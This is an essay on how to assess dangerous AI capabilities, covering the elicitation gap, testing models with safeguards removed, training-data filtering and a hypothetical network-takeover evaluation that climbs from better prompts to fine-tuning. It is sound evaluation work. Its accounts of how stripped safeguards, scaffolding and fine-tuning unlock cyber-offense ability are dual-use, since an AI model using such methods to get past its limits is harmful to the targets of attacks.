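The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get a model to do and what a determined user could get it to do. Better prompts or tools can greatly improve a model's performance on long tasks without changing its weights, because small gains in reliability at each step multiply.

Anthropic's November exercise may have had such a gap. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic says did not necessarily reflect the model's capability and had more to do with particular products and tools. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect what those teams could do with that software, and a better-equipped team might have achieved more with the same model.

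AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for cyber tasks comes from tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on The Last Ones. AISI warns that results under this limit understate what the models can do (reported in Shah, 2026, *Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A fixed low limit makes sense for comparing models over time, but failure under it is poor evidence that a model can't do a task.

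Developers already test some models with fewer safeguards, so that refusals hide less of what the models can do. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra come from a version with fewer restrictions than the ordinary product. Anthropic used a variant of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Testing this way doesn't supply tools or skills that a model lacks. To add those, testers need better software, demonstrations or some fine-tuning.

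Readers often can't judge how hard the testers tried to elicit a capability. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports and found that all were weak on listing the conditions of elicitation. A model's failure on a test is also evidence of inability only if the model was trying to succeed.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can also try to prevent a capability by leaving the relevant knowledge out of the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models pretrained from scratch on text without documents about dangerous biology. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps (300 million tokens) of further training on such documents, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. The filtering did not noticeably harm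 unrelated abilities.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. A search tool can supply the same information, so a claim about a filtered model alone doesn't carry over to one with internet access.

Filtering greatly increases the amount of further training needed to restore the knowledge, but doesn't rule out restoring it. The result supports the claim that a limited amount of further training is unlikely to restore the knowledge, but it doesn't show what would happen after ten times as much. Filtering matters most for models with published weights, because outsiders can easily remove their other safeguards. It should work best for facts that are hard to find elsewhere and hard to infer.

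Leaving a task out of training seems to offer less protection when the capability depends on general skill. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic deliberately avoided training that model on cyber tasks. Opus 5 could not chain many exploits together as Mythos 5 could, but on dangerous tasks it was closer to Mythos 5 than to its own predecessor, Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz thinks the model's smaller size also held it back and that avoiding cyber training won't work for long. About two months later, Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation Anthropic reported.

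### What an assessment could state

Most of these verdicts tell the reader whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not what it would take to change the answer. An assessment could make its claim clearer by stating four things:

1. The fixed conditions. These include the exact version of the model, its safeguards, tools and prompts, the budget for each attempt and the number of attempts.
2. The smallest change known to bring the capability within reach. If the testers found none, they should list the changes they tried.
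3. The people who could make that change, such as any user, customers who can fine-tune the model, the developer's own staff, or anyone at all if the weights are public.
4. The events that would trigger a new assessment, and a date by which it will happen anyway.

Parts of this already exist. METR reports which tasks it used and how much time it had. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds and to withdraw approval if it doesn't. Goemans and colleagues ask for a written procedure for revising the safety case.

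The smallest change that would make the model succeed is the part most often missing from verdicts. It measures what somebody would have to spend or know to get the model to do the task. A margin of safety is similar, but it measures how much harder the dangerous task is than the tasks the model can do, which is further from what an attacker cares about. Testers can look for the smallest change by trying changes in order of cost, starting with better prompts and larger budgets, then new tools, then fine-tuning on a few demonstrations. They don't have to decide whether fine-tuning created a capability or only revealed one, because the assessment reports how much fine-tuning it took either way.

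### Cost, and where to stop

Developers may object that this testing is expensive and has no natural end. Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI roughly $85 per attempt on its 32-step simulation. At that rate, 100 attempts under each of five conditions would cost about $42,500, not counting the experts' time. Testers can also never be sure they have found the smallest change, because the possible prompts, tools and sets of demonstrations are endless.

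Testers don't need to search without limit, though. Clymer and colleagues require only that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with the people who might misuse the model. If the likely attackers are small criminal groups, testers can stop when they have put in clearly more effort than such a group could. They can also stop as soon as an easy change works, because changes that take more effort then matter little. The assessment would make a claim that testers can finish checking, namely that no change up to a certain level of effort brought the capability within reach.

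This reply is fairly convincing for a model that stays on the developer's servers. It is much weaker for one with public weights, because a red team with a few weeks has to match what everyone who downloads the model can do for as long as copies exist. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't effectively withdraw such a model, so making its safety case takes more foresight. Clymer and colleagues concede that it could be hard to show a red team is competitive enough.

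A developer that finds the search too expensive can stop claiming that the model lacks the capability and apply safeguards as if it had it, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. The objection therefore mainly affects developers who want to release a model with fewer safeguards because they believe it can't do harm.

### An assessment from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know whether Model A could help someone with little hacking skill take over a medium-sized company's network. As a stand-in, the developer uses a simulated network where the attack takes 32 steps. Real companies may have defenders watching, which would make the attack harder, but some have weaker protection than the simulation. The developer lists this weaker protection as a known way its argument could fail.

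The testers turn off Model A's safeguards, give it a command line and allow 100 million tokens for each attempt to take over a company network. It fails all 100 attempts, usually at the same stage. The testers then try changes, starting with those that need the fewest resources. Many other testers would stop after the 100 failures and report that Model A cannot take over a company network.

| Change | Effort | Successes in 100 attempts |
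|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 |
| Better prompts | One day | 0 |
| Software that keeps better notes | One week | 0, but the model usually gets past the stage where it had stalled |
| The same software, and fine-tuning on 20 demonstrations of the later steps | Two weeks for one specialist | 4 |

Four successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 10%. If it is 4%, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. At AISI's price, all 400 attempts would cost $34,000. The developer could then write:

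> We turned off Model A's safeguards and gave it a command line and 100 million tokens per attempt. It failed to take over the simulated network in all 100 attempts, so its success rate under these conditions is probably below 3%. It also failed with better prompts and note-keeping software. With that software and fine-tuning on 20 demonstrations, which took one specialist two weeks, it succeeded in 4 of 100 attempts. Only our own staff, or someone who steals the weights, can currently fine-tune the model. We will reassess it within three months, or sooner if someone steals the weights or better software for long tasks appears. We will also reassess it before we offer fine-tuning or publish the weights.

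If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, this is a reasonable argument that ordinary users are unlikely to succeed, though it then rests partly on the security of the weights and not only on what the model is unable to do. If the developer publishes the weights, the argument fails, because anyone who can hire a specialist for two weeks could make the change.

Six weeks later, another company releases free software that helps models keep track of long tasks. This is one of the listed triggers, so the testers run the simulation again. With the software, Model A succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts without any fine-tuning. The smallest change needed for the model to succeed is now a free download that any customer can install, so the developer has to withdraw its claim of inability and rely on safeguards instead.
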